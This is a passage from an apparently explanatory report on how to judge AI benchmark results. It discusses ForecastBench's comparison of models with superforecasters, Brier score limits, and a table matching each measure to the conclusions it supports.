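The human score is also old. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared improving AI systems with superforecasters who last took part in 2024. The newest models and those superforecasters answered no questions in common, so the institute has to adjust both sets of scores for difficulty. It acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

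Parity on the market questions is also weak evidence of equal judgement, because forecasters are given the current market price and any two who stay near it will get similar scores. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that, after correcting for the number of comparisons, none of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 had clearly beaten that price. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. The correction is strict, however, and could hide a small real advantage.

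Nobody knows how much room for improvement is left. If an event really has a 70% chance of happening, even a perfect forecaster has an expected Brier score of

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

The best attainable score depends on how uncertain the events are, which nobody can observe directly. The institute says that matching superforecasters would not mean ForecastBench is saturated, because models may become more accurate than they are.

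### Which measure supports which conclusion

| Measure | What a strong result supports | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation index | The benchmark no longer separates the best models | Whether they are near the ceiling or stuck below it |
| Success on families of easy questions | Models do these tasks dependably | How they do on harder tasks, and how dependable people are |
| Time horizon | Models can complete longer tasks with checkable answers | How well they do work that requires judgement |
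| Best expert attempt | Models beat strong specialists under the same limits | How much better anyone could do |
| Superforecasters' median | Models predict about as well as a skilled group | How close they are to the best possible forecast |

A high saturation index can be reason enough to stop using a benchmark to rank models, even if nobody has solved the task. Conversely, Opus 5.5 has outscored the experts on TasteVal, but the benchmark can still measure progress because its problems allow much higher scores. Of the methods in this section, only TasteVal's repeated experiments directly estimate the best attainable result, and they cover one narrow skill.
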